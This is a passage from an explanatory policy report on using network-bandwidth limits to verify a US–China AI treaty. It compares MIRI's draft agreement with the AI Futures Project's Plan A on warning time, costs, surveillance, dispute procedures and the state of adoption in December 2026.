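| Cables removed from the racks | 72,000 | 12 days | 52 days |
| All backend cables, including those between switches | About 216,000 | 36 days | 76 days |
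| All cables and switches, with none in storage | About 216,000 | Probably months | Months |

In a single hall, the training run accounts for most of the warning time. With ten times as many racks and technicians, restoring the network would take just as long, but the run would take only four days. Other governments would have less than a week's warning if the operator had only unplugged the cables. The warning time therefore shrinks as a country accumulates chips, even if nobody breaks a rule. For this reason, MIRI's draft would let the two governments limit annual chip production.

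A small violation would be quicker to set up and harder to see. Ten people could reconnect 20 racks, enough for a trillion-parameter training run, in two or three days. Inspectors with working cameras would probably notice the rewiring of a whole hall on the first day, but might miss work on 20 racks.

The response also takes time. In MIRI's draft, a government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. After that, the other parties may impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or attack the data centre. They can skip the earlier steps in an emergency. This timetable is fast enough for a 40-day training run but too slow for a four-day one. MIRI would require a government that left the treaty openly to give 12 months' notice, which the others could use to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. But a government could break the treaty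 without notice by ordering its technicians to reconnect the cables.

The two sides could lengthen the warning time by storing the switches in a third country or destroying them. MIRI's draft acknowledges that destroying the chips and the factories that make them would lengthen it much more, since rebuilding might take a decade or more. The draft keeps both because existing AI services are useful and a less costly agreement is more likely to be adopted.

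Easy reversal also has advantages, because a government may accept a limit that it can lift in a few weeks if the danger proves smaller than it feared or the other side cheats. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, governments could have bandwidth limiters ready with a year's notice. Adding one of the stricter checks, such as highly accurate recomputation, would probably hold back training for at least another year, unless AI itself was speeding up research. Engineers could use that time to build security features into chips, so network limits look most useful as a temporary measure.

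### Financial costs and displaced research

If the backend's switches and cables cost a tenth as much as the racks, removing them from a 1,000-rack hall would idle about $400 million of equipment. Operators could sell some of it to licensed training sites, and new inference halls would save money by not installing it. Companies that had just finished building large training clusters would bear most of the loss.

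Leaving chips idle would cost a data centre's owner far more than leaving network cables unused. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, estimates that opening a 100-megawatt data centre a year late would cost its owner more than $500 million, or over 5 per cent of the data centre's total value. That averages about $1.4 million a day, so shutting down for two weeks of rewiring would cost roughly $20 million. Keeping the chips off for the one or two years needed to prepare Plan A's monitoring equipment could cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Network limits that let the chips keep serving customers in the meantime could therefore save much more than they cost, even if they made serving somewhat less efficient.

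MIRI's requirement to gather chips at monitored sites would bring further costs. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, but the owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. The draft suggests that the American government could use its power to take private property, but it would then have to pay compensation.

Network limits would push large experiments to licensed sites. MIRI's draft goes further and restricts the research itself, including work on distributed training and more efficient chips, because a better training method can defeat a limit on hardware. The draft says such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so most scientists would notice little change.

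Plan A would do nearly the opposite and make research on training methods public. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that published discoveries could eventually make large data centres unnecessary, and wanted penalties for spreading such discoveries. The project replied that Plan A is meant to slow such progress, and that restricting what researchers may publish would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that, even with secrecy, if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any breakthrough and could use it on hidden chips. Network limits would benefit most from secrecy about low-communication training, but much of that research is already public.

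### Who would hold the power

Companies with licensed training sites would gain an advantage over everyone else, and the officials who issued the licences would gain power over the companies. MIRI's draft admits that governments could misuse its controls on chips and researchers. It argues that having no agreement would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up in control of superintelligence. That argument works only if the agreement actually prevents superintelligence. Governments could limit the companies' advantage by requiring licensed sites to rent computing time to any developer who met the safety rules.

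Surveillance is a bigger concern in Plan A. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that governments could read almost everything that passes through AI systems. Only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, about 3 per cent of what Google alone had in 2025, would come with a guarantee that nobody stored users' conversations. In the discussion that followed, the AI Futures Project replied that the plan would still work with much more private inference, and that the public would have more insight into powerful AI than under the alternatives. Another commenter doubted that governments would choose the version that protected privacy when they could agree on one that gave them more power.

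A bandwidth cap avoids the problem of surveillance, because the limiter only counts encrypted bytes. A government worried about surveillance could adopt the cap without network taps or recomputation, but it would then have little protection against reinforcement learning.

The same critique finds Plan A's way of settling disputes too vague. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning while they work. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents threaten each other until they agree on a ban. The critique argues that a treaty should instead set procedures for such disputes, especially when each side could cripple the other's economy by shutting down its chips. The AI Futures Project answered that it would welcome a better procedure, and that public research and mutual deterrence would be an improvement even without one.

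Network limits would make some of these disputes easier to settle. According to the critique, radar can detect a missile launch, but experts may never agree that an AI system has become dangerous. A reconnected cable is more like a missile launch, because inspectors can photograph it. Governments would still argue about how high the cap should be, but not about whether a pod with an unauthorised cable had broken the rules.

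MIRI's draft has clearer procedures, but it requires both the United States and China to consent to a surprise inspection of a suspected secret site, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Both countries' intelligence services would keep investigating, and inspectors would already be present at declared sites. For undeclared sites, however, a rule that let either country demand a fixed number of inspections each year without the other's consent would be stronger.

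The political obstacles may outweigh all of these. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote the draft for MIRI, list its drawbacks as lost benefits from better AI, some risk of authoritarian misuse, leaks of sensitive information, losses for industry and financial markets, and the end of the American lead. They acknowledge that neither the American nor the Chinese government is ready to sign. According to the critique of Plan A, the American lead is about eight months, and China probably wouldn't accept such intrusive terms if it expected to catch up. The AI Futures Project replied that whichever country was falling behind would have more reason to want a deal. But the leading country, which would give up the most, also has to sign.

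### Adoption by December 2026

As of December 2026, published work on limiting bandwidth between pods described prototypes and plans, but no adoption by any government or company. Amodo had built a small prototype, as had Sarbakysh and Moskvin, and Lucid was preparing a trial at a partner's cluster. The closest measure in commercial use is Anthropic's limit on data leaving its systems, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin note is meant to make its models harder to steal. The closest measure that a government has enforced is the American limit on links between exported chips, which lasted a year.
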